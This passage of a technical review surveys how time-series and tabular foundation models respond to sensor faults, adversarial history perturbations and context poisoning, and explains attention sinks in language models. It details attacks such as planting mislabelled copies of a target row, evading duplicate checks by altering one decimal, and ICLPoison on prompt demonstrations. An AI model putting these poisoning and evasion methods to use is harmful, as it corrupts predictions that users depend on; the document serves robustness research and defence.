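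Spikes and stuck sensors are fairly comparable because both affect a share of the sensors that grows with severity, up to one half. A spike is a single reading up to 7.5 standard deviations off. A stuck sensor produces no extreme value, but it removes the series' recent movement, and nothing marks the flat stretch as a fault. Windmann and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for Chronos-2's results, though they didn't isolate its effect. GITCO's moving average would leave such a stretch unchanged.

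Which fault is worst depends on the task. When Windmann and colleagues forecast only the oil temperature from the ETTh1 data over the same 96 hours, faults in the recorded values became the worst kind for all seven models. On the other two datasets, about air pollution in Beijing and the output of a wind turbine, each model forecast a single series six hours ahead. Chronos-2's error rose by at most 23% and 16% respectively, but its forecasts were already poor without faults. They were about as good as repeating the last reading for air pollution and slightly worse for the turbine.

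A single spike can still be dangerous for some versions of a model. Windmann and colleagues compared 14 versions of PatchTST for the Beijing data, all within 3% of the best one on clean validation data. In the four that combined larger internal vectors with a high learning rate, spikes were the worst fault and multiplied the error by 2.4 on average, and by 3.5 in the version they would have selected. In the other ten, the worst fault was noise, which multiplied the error by 1.3. Because all 14 have the same basic architecture, including its attention, the difference must come from the settings and what the models learned. A user who checked only accuracy on clean data would have had no warning of it.

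### How one outlier reaches every patch

A spike can alter a forecast before attention begins. TimesFM encodes each patch of 32 readings as one vector, so a bad reading changes the model's only representation of the 31 good ones in its patch. In a smaller patch, a bad reading shares its vector with fewer good ones, and in the original Chronos every reading is its own token.

Normalization can carry the damage to all the other patches. Since Chronos-2 normalizes every reading with the mean m and standard deviation s of the whole history, one outlier changes every normalized value. Suppose a history has 512 readings, of which 511 have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining one is a spike of height K. Then:

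m = K / 512

s² = (511 + K²) / 512 − m²

The table shows the result for several spikes. Its last row replaces the spike with a 32-step patch that sits 10 units too high.

| Fault in the history | Standard deviation s | Size of ordinary variation after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| One spike of 10 | 1.09 | 92% |
| One spike of 50 | 2.42 | 41% |
| One spike of 100 | 4.53 | 22% |
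| One patch raised by 10 | 2.62 | 38% |

With a spike of 50, a daily cycle reaches the network at 41% of its normal height, even in patches far from the spike. Chronos-2 then applies an inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses the spike, but only after the spike has shrunk everything else. A modest shift in level that lasts for a whole patch shrinks the rest of the series as much as a very tall spike does.

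At the end, the model multiplies its output by s and adds m. This would cancel the shrinkage if the network handled small cycles exactly as it handles large ones. Neural networks don't, so the forecast may suffer, but we can't tell by how much from the arithmetic alone. A spike affects the scaling of less of the history in TimesFM 2.5, where running statistics should limit the effect to the spike's own patch and later ones.

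Experiments by Windmann and colleagues provide some evidence that normalization spreads faults. They added a similar step, called reversible instance normalization, to four models that don't use attention: a linear model, a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a plain feed-forward network. The step improved average accuracy on clean data for ETTh1 and Traffic. But on all four datasets, and in each of three rounds of training, it raised both the average error under the worst fault and the ratio of that error to the error on clean data.

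The worst fault for the recurrent network on the wind-turbine data raised its error by 6% before the change and by about 45% after it. This network is a close relative of the LSTM, so part of the LSTM's resistance in *TS-Fault* may come from not rescaling each history.

Windmann and colleagues say that altered means and standard deviations could explain the pattern but that they haven't isolated the cause. A direct test would be to leave the spike in the history and compute m and s from the other readings. If the forecast recovered, the cause would be the scaling rather than attention to the spike.

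### Large shifts that do no harm

Normalization also makes the size of a shift a poor guide to its harm. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show that a forecaster f which normalizes each history in this way satisfies, for any positive a and any b:

f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b

Multiplying the history x by a and adding b changes its mean m to am + b and multiplies its standard deviation s by a. The normalized history (x − m)/s therefore stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from it. If the history and the future both rise by 1,000, the forecast also rises by 1,000 and the error doesn't change. Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. It held almost exactly for TimesFM 2.5, and it held for Chronos-2 except for a 0.78% deviation under a very large shift, which they attributed to rounding.

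They then compared nine pairs of conditions in three traffic datasets: weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter times, and most sensors with a group in another area. They measured the shift within each pair in three ways, including the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one set of readings would have to move to match the other. In seven of the nine pairs, both models forecast at least as well after the shift as before it.

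In the dataset LargeST-SD, the quieter hours had the largest distance from their comparison group, 142 vehicles per 15 minutes, yet the models' errors fell by about a third. Weekends had the smallest distance, 55 vehicles, and the errors rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM, though the TimesFM rise could be chance. Over all nine cases, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the harm to the forecasts was −0.47, with a p-value of 0.20. The correlation disappeared when Bishi and colleagues allowed for some periods being easier to forecast than others. Nine cases from road traffic can't show what happens with other data, but they don't support a filter that treats the largest shift as the most harmful.

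Chronos-2's weekend failure occurred almost entirely on Saturdays, when its error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. The length of the history may explain the difference. Its 512 steps of 15 minutes cover 128 hours, a little over five days, so from 8 a.m. on Saturday it contains nothing from the previous weekend. On Sunday it includes the Saturday just past. The patches in a Saturday's history are not faulty, but the history lacks an example of a weekend, which removing or smoothing patches cannot supply.

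Bishi and colleagues cut the average weekend error from 26.1 to 21.6 vehicles by using Chronos-2 on weekdays and a plain historical average on weekends. A method that adjusted the model to each new history raised the error to 27.8.

These findings are compatible with the very large errors in *TS-Fault*. Normalization removes a change of level that covers the whole history, but not one that begins partway through. In that case, the model has to predict whether the series will stay at the new level or return to the old one.

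### Histories altered by an attacker

An attacker can choose changes that an accident would almost never produce. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six frozen forecasters, using 128-step histories from eight GIFT-Eval datasets. They limited the share of steps the attacker could change (25% to 100%) and the size of the change to any one step.

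The two main attacks were projected gradient descent and SimBA. Projected gradient descent, which needs access to the model's internals, calculates how the forecast error responds to each reading, nudges the readings in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this 300 times. SimBA needs only the model's forecasts. It tries one change after another and keeps those that increase the error.

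Averaged over the budgets, TimesFM's error rose by 15 to 49 times its clean value under projected gradient descent, depending on the dataset, and by 1 to 4 times under SimBA. SimBA affected the other models less, raising error by 5% to 111% for Chronos and 6% to 72% for Moirai. UniTS, a model pretrained on several tasks, was the most resistant, and its error rose by at most 23%.

Comparisons between models need care. Zhang and colleagues report no gradient attack on Chronos or on TabPFN-TS, a forecaster based on the tabular model TabPFN, because both convert their input into discrete values that limit access to gradients. TimeMoE seemed to resist the gradient attack, but SimBA hurt it more than the gradient attack did on every dataset. TimeMoE's design probably hides useful gradients without making the model much safer.

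The perturbations that Zhang and colleagues call minimal can cover much of the history. Even the lowest budget behind these averages lets the attacker change 32 of the 128 steps, a full TimesFM patch, and the average budget is 80 steps. Oddly, the paper's formula limits each change to a multiple of the history's variance, not its standard deviation. If the code applies this formula to raw data, the limit in standard deviations depends on the scale of the series. With a multiple of 0.25, the attacker could move each reading by 25 units, or 2.5 standard deviations, when the standard deviation is 10, but by only a fortieth of a standard deviation when it is 0.1.

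The attacks could also steer a forecast toward a chosen result, such as a reversed trend or a slow upward drift. Changing the overall shape was easier than changing a few selected steps. For a company that buys electricity or stock based on forecasts, a plausible drift could be worse than an absurd number that someone would notice.

The position of a change also matters. Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly the attack's objective responded to a tiny change at each step and marked the 25 most sensitive steps in each history. The steps just before the forecast came up most often. Partly for this reason, their attacks change the last steps by default, so the attacks' success isn't separate evidence for the pattern. A last-value forecast depends entirely on the final step, and recent readings are the best guide to the near future in many series, so the pattern need not come from attention.

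Zhang and colleagues found that when an attacker could change half of the steps in the history, extending it from 128 to 512 steps increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. But the attacker could then change 256 steps instead of 64, so we can't tell from this result whether a longer history dilutes the effect of a fixed number of bad readings.

### Where forecasters attend

None of these studies of faults and attacks measured attention. The clearest picture of it comes from an astronomy paper, *StarEmbed* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used forecasting models to classify about 40,000 stars by how their brightness varies. *StarEmbed* plotted the attention of two models for one star. Chronos concentrated on the extremes of brightness, while Moirai spread its attention over the whole cycle. Li and colleagues think this is because Chronos reads single measurements and Moirai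 reads patches.

This one example shows that a forecasting model can give heavy attention to extreme values, but not that doing so is harmful. The peak of a variable star is useful information, and Chronos classified the stars better than Moirai did. In *TS-Fault*, the local shock raised the median error of the two models by only 3% and 2%. If attention to extremes were a serious weakness of Chronos, the shock would probably have raised its error more, though the two studies used different data and tasks.

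*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) examines attention in Chronos-Bolt, a faster version of Chronos that reads patches. It compares patches that vary slowly with patches that vary quickly. With large patches, the model represents the two kinds in almost separate parts of its internal space, and the slow patches dominate the attention scores. The forecasts show a similar bias toward slow variation. Given a signal that mixed a slow and a fast wave, a version with 16-step patches largely failed to reproduce the fast one.

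This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that anomalies capture attention. Pandey and colleagues name bursts of volatility as one kind of poisoning, but a burst varies quickly, so a model like Chronos-Bolt might attend to it less than to the calm patches around it. A lasting shift in level varies slowly and might receive more attention. A single spike contains slow and fast components equally, so the finding gives no clear prediction for it.

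Attention only partly determines how a model reacts to an outlier. Yu and colleagues use outliers as their example of several design choices acting together. One is whether the model turns readings into discrete tokens, which favors local detail over the wider context. Another is the error measure used in training. Models trained on squared or quantile errors pull their forecasts toward the mean or median more strongly than models trained to predict tokens.

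*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) tests which internal features affect the forecasts of the largest version of the original Chronos. Mishra trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's activity into 8,192 features, then removed features one at a time and measured the forecast error. In a middle layer, removing the most important feature raised the error score by 38.6, compared with 1.3 for the median feature. About 1,000 of this layer's features were linked to upward shifts in level, and only 45 to seasonality. Mishra concludes that detecting abrupt changes is central to how the model forecasts.

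All 392 removals made the forecast worse, but this is weaker evidence that every tested feature matters than Mishra takes it to be. In a larger run on the final encoder layer, removing each of 200 different features worsened the forecast by almost the same amount, with an average rise of 2.37 and a maximum of 2.44. Such uniform rises probably come from something the removals have in common, such as replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. A shared cause can't explain the very large effects in the middle layer. Those effects, together with the many level-shift features there, suggest that Chronos reacts strongly to sudden changes of level, which would improve forecasts when the change is real and distort them when a sensor has merely lost its calibration.

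## One mislabelled row in a table

The row in a table that most harms a prediction can look ordinary, unlike a spike or a stuck sensor in a forecaster's history. Its features exactly match those of the query row, and only its label is wrong.

### How a model predicts from labelled rows

An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest or a logistic regression, has to be trained anew on every table. A tabular foundation model doesn't, because its developers have already trained it, mostly on synthetic tables generated from random causal rules. In a single forward pass, it roughly approximates a Bayesian calculation of each label's probability, given the rows in the context and the kinds of table it was trained on.

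Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the company behind the model TabPFN, describes the steps. The network first relates each value to the rest of its column, then merges the values of each row into one vector. For context rows, this vector also contains the label. Attention layers then update every row's vector with information from the context rows. In the final vote, the probability of a label is the total attention weight on the context rows with that label, averaged over several heads. Prior Labs describes this as a soft version of nearest-neighbour search, in which more similar rows have more weight. The model compares the vectors that the layers have computed, so two rows with quite different features can still count as neighbours.

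TabICL, the other model in this section, uses a small network that reads only the query row's final vector and outputs the label, with no such vote. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a simple rule that reproduces most of TabICL's predictions. The rule averages the final vectors of the context rows in each class to get one centre per class, then chooses the class whose centre is closest to the query row. Over 49 datasets, the rule was right 85.4% of the time and TabICL 86.4%.

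By this rule, TabICL should be hard to poison. If a class has 1,200 rows in the context, one mislabelled row contributes less than a thousandth of the class's centre.

### Copies of the target row

Alparslan tested TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5 on 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical features. He chose datasets that both models classify well, cut each to at most 3,000 rows, and used four fifths of those rows (432 to 2,400) as context. He drew 1,480 targets from the remaining rows. He assumed an attacker who knows the target's features and can overwrite rows in the source of the context, but needs no access to the model.

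For each target, Alparslan replaced between one and five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target, but with the wrong label. In a control arm, he replaced the same rows with correctly labelled copies, so any difference between the arms must come from the label. He counted only targets the model had classified correctly before the attack, 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of these predictions that flipped, averaged over the datasets.

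| Wrong-label copies | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

Even five copies made up at most 1.2% of the context. Copies with the true label flipped almost no correct predictions, and a single one corrected 79% of TabICL's errors and 84% of TabPFN's.

The attack barely changed the model's performance on the other test rows. Alparslan measured this performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random row of one class above a random row of the other. The AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.01 on any dataset. One flipped prediction among 600 test rows lowers accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points. An operator who monitors overall performance would therefore probably not notice the attack.

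The averages hide large differences between datasets. On a dataset of brain-wave recordings, used to predict whether a person's eyes are open, a single copy flipped every prediction of both models. On a pulsar dataset, one copy flipped none, but three copies flipped all of them.

### How one copy swings the vote in TabPFN

Because TabPFN's weights are votes, Alparslan could see where each flipped prediction came from. The table gives the average vote for the targets that flipped. The first two rows describe the same targets before and after the attack, and the last row covers the larger group that flipped under three copies.

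| Context | Rows with the true label | Genuine rows with the wrong label | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 89.0% | 11.0% | none |
| One copy | 23.5% | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| Three copies | 4.1% | 24.1% | 71.7% |

With one copy, the wrong label wins by 76.5% to 23.5%, although the copy itself has only 31% of the vote. If the copy had taken this share proportionally from all the other rows, the genuine rows would have kept 69%, still divided 89 to 11, with 61.4% for the true label and 7.6% for the wrong one. The wrong label would then have had 7.6 + 31 = 38.6%, and the prediction would not have changed. It changed because the share of the genuine rows of the wrong class rose to 45.5% instead of falling to 7.6%.

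A single attention calculation with fixed scores can't produce this result. Adding a row would shrink the weights of all the other rows by the same factor, leaving their ratios unchanged, but the ratio of wrong-label to true-label weight among the genuine rows rose about 16 times, from 0.12 to 1.94. In a single softmax, that would take an extra 2.8 points of score for every genuine row of the wrong class, relative to the true class. The scores can change because the copy's label can affect the vectors of other rows through TabPFN's 24 layers of attention before the vote. Alparslan's measurements don't show whether the target's query, the context rows' keys, or both changed.

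Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, found the same kind of interaction in five tabular models that predict numbers rather than classes. In all five, changing one context label changed how strongly the prediction responded to another. Most of the interaction disappeared when they treated the attention scores as constants in the calculation, so it depends mainly on those scores. Untrained copies of the models showed far less of it, which suggests the models learn it in training.

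The title of Nguyen and colleagues' paper refers to an error that is easy to make with this kind of measurement. The software rescales the labels to a fixed mean and spread before the network receives them, but ordinary derivatives also include how the network would respond to labels without that mean and spread. The researchers removed that part before concluding that labels interact.

TabPFN also shows that a row's influence can be more than twice its attention weight. The copy had 31% of the weight, but replacing a random row with it raised the wrong label's share by 65.5 percentage points. Some of that change could come from losing the random row, but one random row among thousands rarely matters.

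In TabPFN, the copy mostly captures attention, as Pandey and colleagues suppose that odd patches do in a forecaster. An average row in a context of 2,400 has 0.04% of the attention weight, and the copy had the largest weight of any row for 83% of the flipped targets. A wine dataset was an exception. One copy flipped 92% of the predictions there but had the largest weight for only 14% of the flipped targets, and genuine rows of the wrong class supplied 77% of the vote.

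The weights also suggest a likely reason why a single copy has less effect on some datasets. The copy received under 5% of the vote on the pulsar data and under 2% on a dataset about aircraft control. TabPFN seems to spread its vote over many rows in these tables, so a perfect match counts for less.

### How the target row turns in TabICL

In TabICL, the centres of the two classes hardly moved, as the rule of Biloš and colleagues implies. They turned by less than 4 degrees, while the final vector of a flipped target turned by about 39 degrees on average with one copy in the context and about 59 degrees with five.

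To track the direction, Alparslan divided the target's similarity to the wrong centre by its similarity to the true centre, so a ratio above 1 means the wrong centre is closer. With one copy, the ratio rose from 0.82 to 1.05 for targets that flipped and from 0.75 to 0.90 for those that did not. The ratio is only an approximate guide to flipping, since about a quarter of the flipped targets were still closer to the true centre.

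The target's neighbours also changed. Before the attack, about one of its 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label. Afterwards, about 21 did for flipped targets and 7 for the others. Alparslan treats this as a result of the turn, not its cause, because the network that outputs the label takes only the target's own vector as input.

It isn't clear that the target's vector turns because the copy captures its attention. Biloš and colleagues found no layer in TabICL that concentrates its attention sharply on a few rows, but they looked at contexts without a planted copy. Alparslan measured the vectors but not the attention. To settle the question, someone would have to block attention to the copy and check whether the target's vector still turns.

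### The same copies in trained models

Alparslan also trained three ordinary classifiers on the poisoned tables, again with a separate run for each target. A single copy with the wrong label flipped 98.7% of a random forest's predictions, 52% of CatBoost's (another method based on decision trees), and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. The weakness therefore isn't unique to foundation models.

The random forest grows 100 trees, each on a random sample of the rows drawn with replacement, and a given row appears in about 63% of the samples. Each tree keeps splitting until every group of rows at the end of a branch has a single label. The target has the same features as its mislabelled copy, so in any tree trained on the copy, it ends up in the same group and gets the wrong label. This happens in about 63 of the 100 trees, enough for a majority. The only targets still classified correctly had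 a genuine duplicate with the true label.

A logistic regression has one coefficient per feature and fits them to all rows at once, so one row among hundreds or thousands barely changes them. This rigidity also makes it less accurate on many tables. Its average AUC was 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

On a dataset of breast-tumour measurements, however, logistic regression performed almost as well as TabPFN, with an AUC of 0.995 against 0.997. One mislabelled copy flipped 2% of the regression's correct predictions and 90% of TabPFN's. For a table like this, a user who can't fully trust the source of the rows might be better off with logistic regression.

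CatBoost flipped about as often as TabICL, but on different datasets. The two foundation models tended to be vulnerable on the same datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.80, while CatBoost's correlations with them were only 0.10 and 0.21. Vulnerability therefore doesn't depend on the dataset alone.

### Is it a sound inference from forged evidence?

Alparslan argues that the foundation models make no inference error. They treat every context row as an observation and cannot check its label. An exact copy of the target is the closest evidence one row can provide, so a model that takes the copy's label as correct should change its prediction. He points out that the predictions follow the copy's label in both directions and that more copies have more effect. Contrary evidence also matters, as one wrong copy never flipped the prediction for a target that had a genuine duplicate with the true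 label.

A short calculation shows when a flip would be justified. Let p be the probability of the wrong label before the copy arrives, and r the share of labels in the table that are recording errors. If errors strike at random, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of the wrong label after one copy = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

The odds exceed 1 exactly when p is larger than r, so the prediction should flip if an unusual case is more likely than a recording error. With an error rate of 5%, a target that starts with an 11% probability of the wrong label should rise to 70%, and one that starts at 3% should rise to 37%. In TabPFN, the targets that flipped rose from 11% to 76.5% on average, and those that didn't flip rose from 3% to 31%. These averages fit Alparslan's interpretation fairly well.

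The formula fits individual datasets less well. In a dataset on forged banknotes, TabPFN initially gave the wrong label a probability below 0.05% for the targets that flipped, and one mislabelled copy raised it to about 75%. Under the formula, that jump implies a label error rate below one in 2,000, but the context had only 1,097 rows from which to estimate it. Either the original prediction was overconfident or the model gave the copy too much weight.

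The properties Alparslan lists are also weak evidence for sound inference, because a crude rule has them too. A classifier that takes a majority vote among the nearest few rows follows the label, responds to more copies and counts genuine duplicates as contrary evidence. A stricter test would use artificial tables with a known error rate and check whether the probabilities change by the right amount.

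The number of copies also matters, because the models treat each extra copy of a row as further evidence. Five rows that agree to the last digit in 30 measured features are very unlikely to be independent observations. A careful statistician would suspect a copying error or a forgery and count them once at most. The models' inference is sound, at best, only if the rows are genuine and independent, and an attacker violates that assumption.

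Whichever reading is right, the harmful row is not an outlier. A filter that discards rows far from the rest would keep it, because its features are as typical as the target's. A filter that keeps only the rows most relevant to the query would rank it first. Some tabular models fetch the nearest rows from a large database to use as context. Alparslan notes that this search is certain to select the copy, which then has fewer genuine rows to offset it.

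### A proof for a very simple transformer

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that altering one example can force any prediction from a much simpler model. The model has one attention layer without the softmax and performs regression on data where each label is a weighted sum of the features.

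Write x₁ to x_M for the features of the M examples in the context and y₁ to y_M for their labels. Let u be the query's features after multiplication by a matrix that the model has learned. Earlier work had shown that, after the training described below, the prediction takes this form:

prediction = (y₁(x₁ · u) + … + y_M(x_M · u)) / M

The attacker replaces one example with features x* and label y*, and wants the prediction to equal t. Let S be the sum of the terms for the other examples. The attacker then needs:

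(y*(x* · u) + S) / M = t

which gives y* = (Mt − S) / (x* · u)

This label exists unless x* · u is zero, which has probability zero if the attacker draws x* at random from the usual distribution of features. The attacker can also fix any nonzero label and solve for the features. The other examples can't prevent this, because the attacker only has to cancel their sum.

Suppose there are 40 examples with 20 features each, S is 80, and the attacker wants a prediction of 10. The forged term must then be 400 − 80 = 320. For simplicity, let u equal the query's features, whose squared length is typically about 20 here. If the attacker copies the query, the label has to be 320 / 20 = 16. If the attacker uses an unrelated example, for which x* · u might be 4.5, the label has to be about 71. Ordinary labels here have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a label of 16 is far less conspicuous than one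 of 71.

The proof has narrow assumptions. The training tasks are unlimited in number and free of noise, their features follow a normal distribution, and training follows an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent from a particular starting point. The attacker must know the learned matrix, the query and the other examples, and may use numbers of any size. TabPFN's probabilities are averages of labels that are each 0 or 1, so a forged row cannot carry an arbitrarily large label and can gain influence only through its weight and its effect on other rows.

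Anwar and colleagues had more mixed results when they attacked larger models, eight-layer GPT-2-type transformers trained on the same regression tasks. Altering the features of one example often brought the prediction close to the chosen value, but altering labels alone usually took several examples. Forgeries calculated from the formula above disrupted these models' predictions but did not steer them to the chosen value.

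Further training on attacked examples helped. Models trained against three altered examples also resisted seven, though training against false labels somewhat reduced accuracy on clean data. This training changes the weights, so someone using a frozen model can't apply it. Longer contexts also helped against a fixed number of altered examples, but not against a fixed share. It is therefore unclear how Alparslan's results would carry over from 2,400 rows to the million that TabPFN-3 accepts. A copy would still be the closest row, but many more rows might be nearly as close.

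### Attacks on average accuracy, and earlier work on prompts

Biloš and colleagues also poisoned contexts, with much weaker results. They tried to lower a model's accuracy over all test rows rather than on a particular target. On 24 datasets, flipping the labels of the context rows closest to the others lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2, 3.3 for TabICLv2 and 2.8 for a third model, Mitra. A single mislabelled row at the centre of a class lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, which could be chance.

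These findings agree with Alparslan's. The centre of a class can be far from every actual row, so a false label there may be only weak evidence about any applicant. A copy of one applicant's record is strong evidence about that applicant but weak evidence about the rest. Averaging over all test rows would hide the damage in either experiment.

Biloš and colleagues think the first attack exposes a weakness in how TabPFN and TabICL read out their predictions, because it hurt them more than it hurt an ordinary neural network trained on the same rows. But it also lowered the accuracy of XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, by 4.8 points, so the attack may hurt any model that relies on local patterns.

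Researchers first found this problem in language models. A prompt can include demonstrations, which are solved examples that serve as labelled rows. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the text of demonstrations, chosen to disturb the model's internal states. Their method, ICLPoison, lowered performance on several tasks and models, including GPT-4, which is now several generations old. It was not designed to produce a particular answer, unlike the attacks that Anwar and colleagues later studied.

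Before Alparslan's experiment, work on tables had studied other attacks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that slightly alter the query row but not the context. As a defence, it proposes gradually replacing context rows with examples altered in the same way. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider can use mislabelled copies of a person's record to infer whether that person is in the database. If it takes unusually many copies to flip a prediction, the context probably contains the genuine record.

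As a remedy, *TabPATE* gives the model a synthetic context, with a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect that context. This limit should also weaken the effect of a single planted copy. It would do less against several copies, and an operator would have to rebuild the synthetic context before the model could use new records in a prediction.

### Checking for duplicates

Alparslan proposes searching for exact duplicates of the query row as a defence, a search that was certain to catch his planted copies. It has to run before every prediction because the operator doesn't know which query an attacker is targeting.

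The average false-alarm rate of 2% comes mostly from a few datasets. The rate was zero to three decimal places on 19 of the 30 datasets, but 9% on spam emails, 19% on the wine data and 29% on mammography data, where one target had 708 genuine duplicates in the context. Tables of categorical features, such as sex, region and contract type, would probably have many more genuine duplicates, but Alparslan tested only numerical features.

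Even a 2% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one query in 10,000 is under attack, the check raises about 200 false alarms for each real one. Alparslan therefore treats an alarm as a reason to recheck the prediction, not as proof of an attack.

Flagging only duplicates with conflicting labels would eliminate the false alarms on all the clean data except the mammography data, but it would also miss nearly all the attacks. This is because 1,463 of the 1,480 targets had no genuine duplicate whose label could conflict with the copy's.

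Deleting duplicates automatically would also do harm. In the control arm, one copy with the true label corrected most of the wrong predictions, so a genuine duplicate can be the most useful row in the context. A more cautious response would be to predict once with the duplicates and once without, and pass the case to a person if the two answers differ.

An attacker who knows about the check can easily avoid it by changing one feature in the last decimal place, so that the copy is no longer exact. Alparslan acknowledges that similar rows would escape the check, but didn't measure how quickly the attack weakens as the copy becomes less like the target. Such a tiny change would probably make little difference to the model. The operator could search for near matches instead, but this would raise more false alarms. It would still miss a row whose features look different but whose vector inside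 the model is close to the target's. An attacker would need knowledge of the model to construct such a row, but not to copy the target.

Another option is to have the model predict each context row's label from the other rows and flag any row whose label differs from the prediction. This should catch a single mislabelled copy of the target, since the model classified the target correctly before the attack. But it would also flag many unpoisoned rows. The two models misclassified about 11% or 12% of Alparslan's targets without any attack, and rows that are hard to classify are often the most useful ones to have in the context. The test could also miss several copies added together, because each would make the others' label look right.

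## Tokens that draw heavy attention in language and image models

In TabPFN, the mislabelled copy usually had the largest attention weight of any row, and because the weights there act as votes, a large weight was a reasonable sign of a harmful row. A filter that simply deletes whatever draws the most attention is unsafe in many language models, because the first token in the prompt gets the most attention, whatever it is, and deleting it can ruin the output.

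### Why the first token collects attention

The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the context is relevant. For example, a head that matches pronouns with names has nothing to match when the model processes a comma, but its weights still can't all be zero. During training, the surplus attention tends to settle on a few tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

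They argue that the first tokens become sinks because a language model's tokens can draw only on earlier ones. Every later token can draw on the first token, but only those in the second half of the text can draw on a token in the middle. Training can therefore turn the first tokens into sinks most easily.

Xiao and colleagues came across the problem while trying to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has read, so its memory use grows as a conversation gets longer. The obvious way to limit this is to keep only the most recent tokens. The researchers tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

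| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the real opening words, so the model depended on having tokens in those positions but very little on what they were.

Removing a sink token can do a lot of damage even though the token has no useful content. Suppose a sink receives 80% of a head's attention and has a value vector close to zero. The other tokens share the remaining 20%, so the head adds little to the model's computation. Without the sink, the softmax scales the other weights up so that they sum to 100%. Each becomes five times as large, and so does the head's output. The same thing happens in many heads and layers at once.

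Dropping the first tokens damaged some models more than others, raising perplexity from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens permanently. This let several models process texts of up to 4 million tokens, although they still couldn't use the dropped middle part of the text.

### Four numbers that a model can't do without

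Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what sets these tokens apart inside the network in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Between layers, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical number has a magnitude of about 0.2, but up to four numbers across a whole text are far larger, ranging from about 480 to 2,600 in one example. These massive activations always occur at the same two places in the list, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them.

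Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. When they set these few numbers to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and its perplexity became infinite. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts changed accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The model therefore depends on these numbers, but they contain almost no information about the text and act like constants learned in training.

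In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the process a step further back. They found that whether a token develops massive activations depends on a single number in the input to one of the network's feed-forward blocks. The position of this number is fixed for each model.

A filter that looks for outliers in a model's activations would flag these tokens first, but removing their outliers would be among the most harmful changes it could make.

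### Models trained without sinks

Changing the architecture can remove most of this behaviour. Xiao and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that the attention weights can add up to less than 100%. This only partly worked, because the small model they trained still relied on its first few tokens. Putting the same learned placeholder token at the start of every training text worked better, and the model then needed only that token as a sink.

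In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. They call this a gate, but it is a trained part of the model, unrelated to a filter's gate. The model can use it to shrink the output of a head whose output isn't useful, so the head doesn't need a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

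Another version, which applied the gate to the value vectors instead, cut the largest activations from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. A model can therefore have sinks without massive activations, and a detector that checks only for them will miss some sinks.

In a comparison of these models, sinks did little harm until the text was longer than the models were trained to handle. On RULER, a test of long-text skills, the gated and ordinary models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, 79.8 and 79.5. After Qiu and colleagues extended both to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the change in how the model encodes positions.

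Most users can't retrain a model to remove its sinks, and retraining may just replace one kind of sink with another. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks in that model to three interacting components, but notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these. In image transformers, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that add almost nothing from sinks that pass shared information to other tokens. Gating removed the first kind but produced many more of the second. The variant that suppressed the second kind most strongly did worse on later tasks, so having fewer sinks doesn't necessarily make a model better.

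### Weight times value

Each token adds its weight times its value vector to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of this product instead of the weight alone:

size of contribution of segment i = aᵢ × (length of vᵢ)

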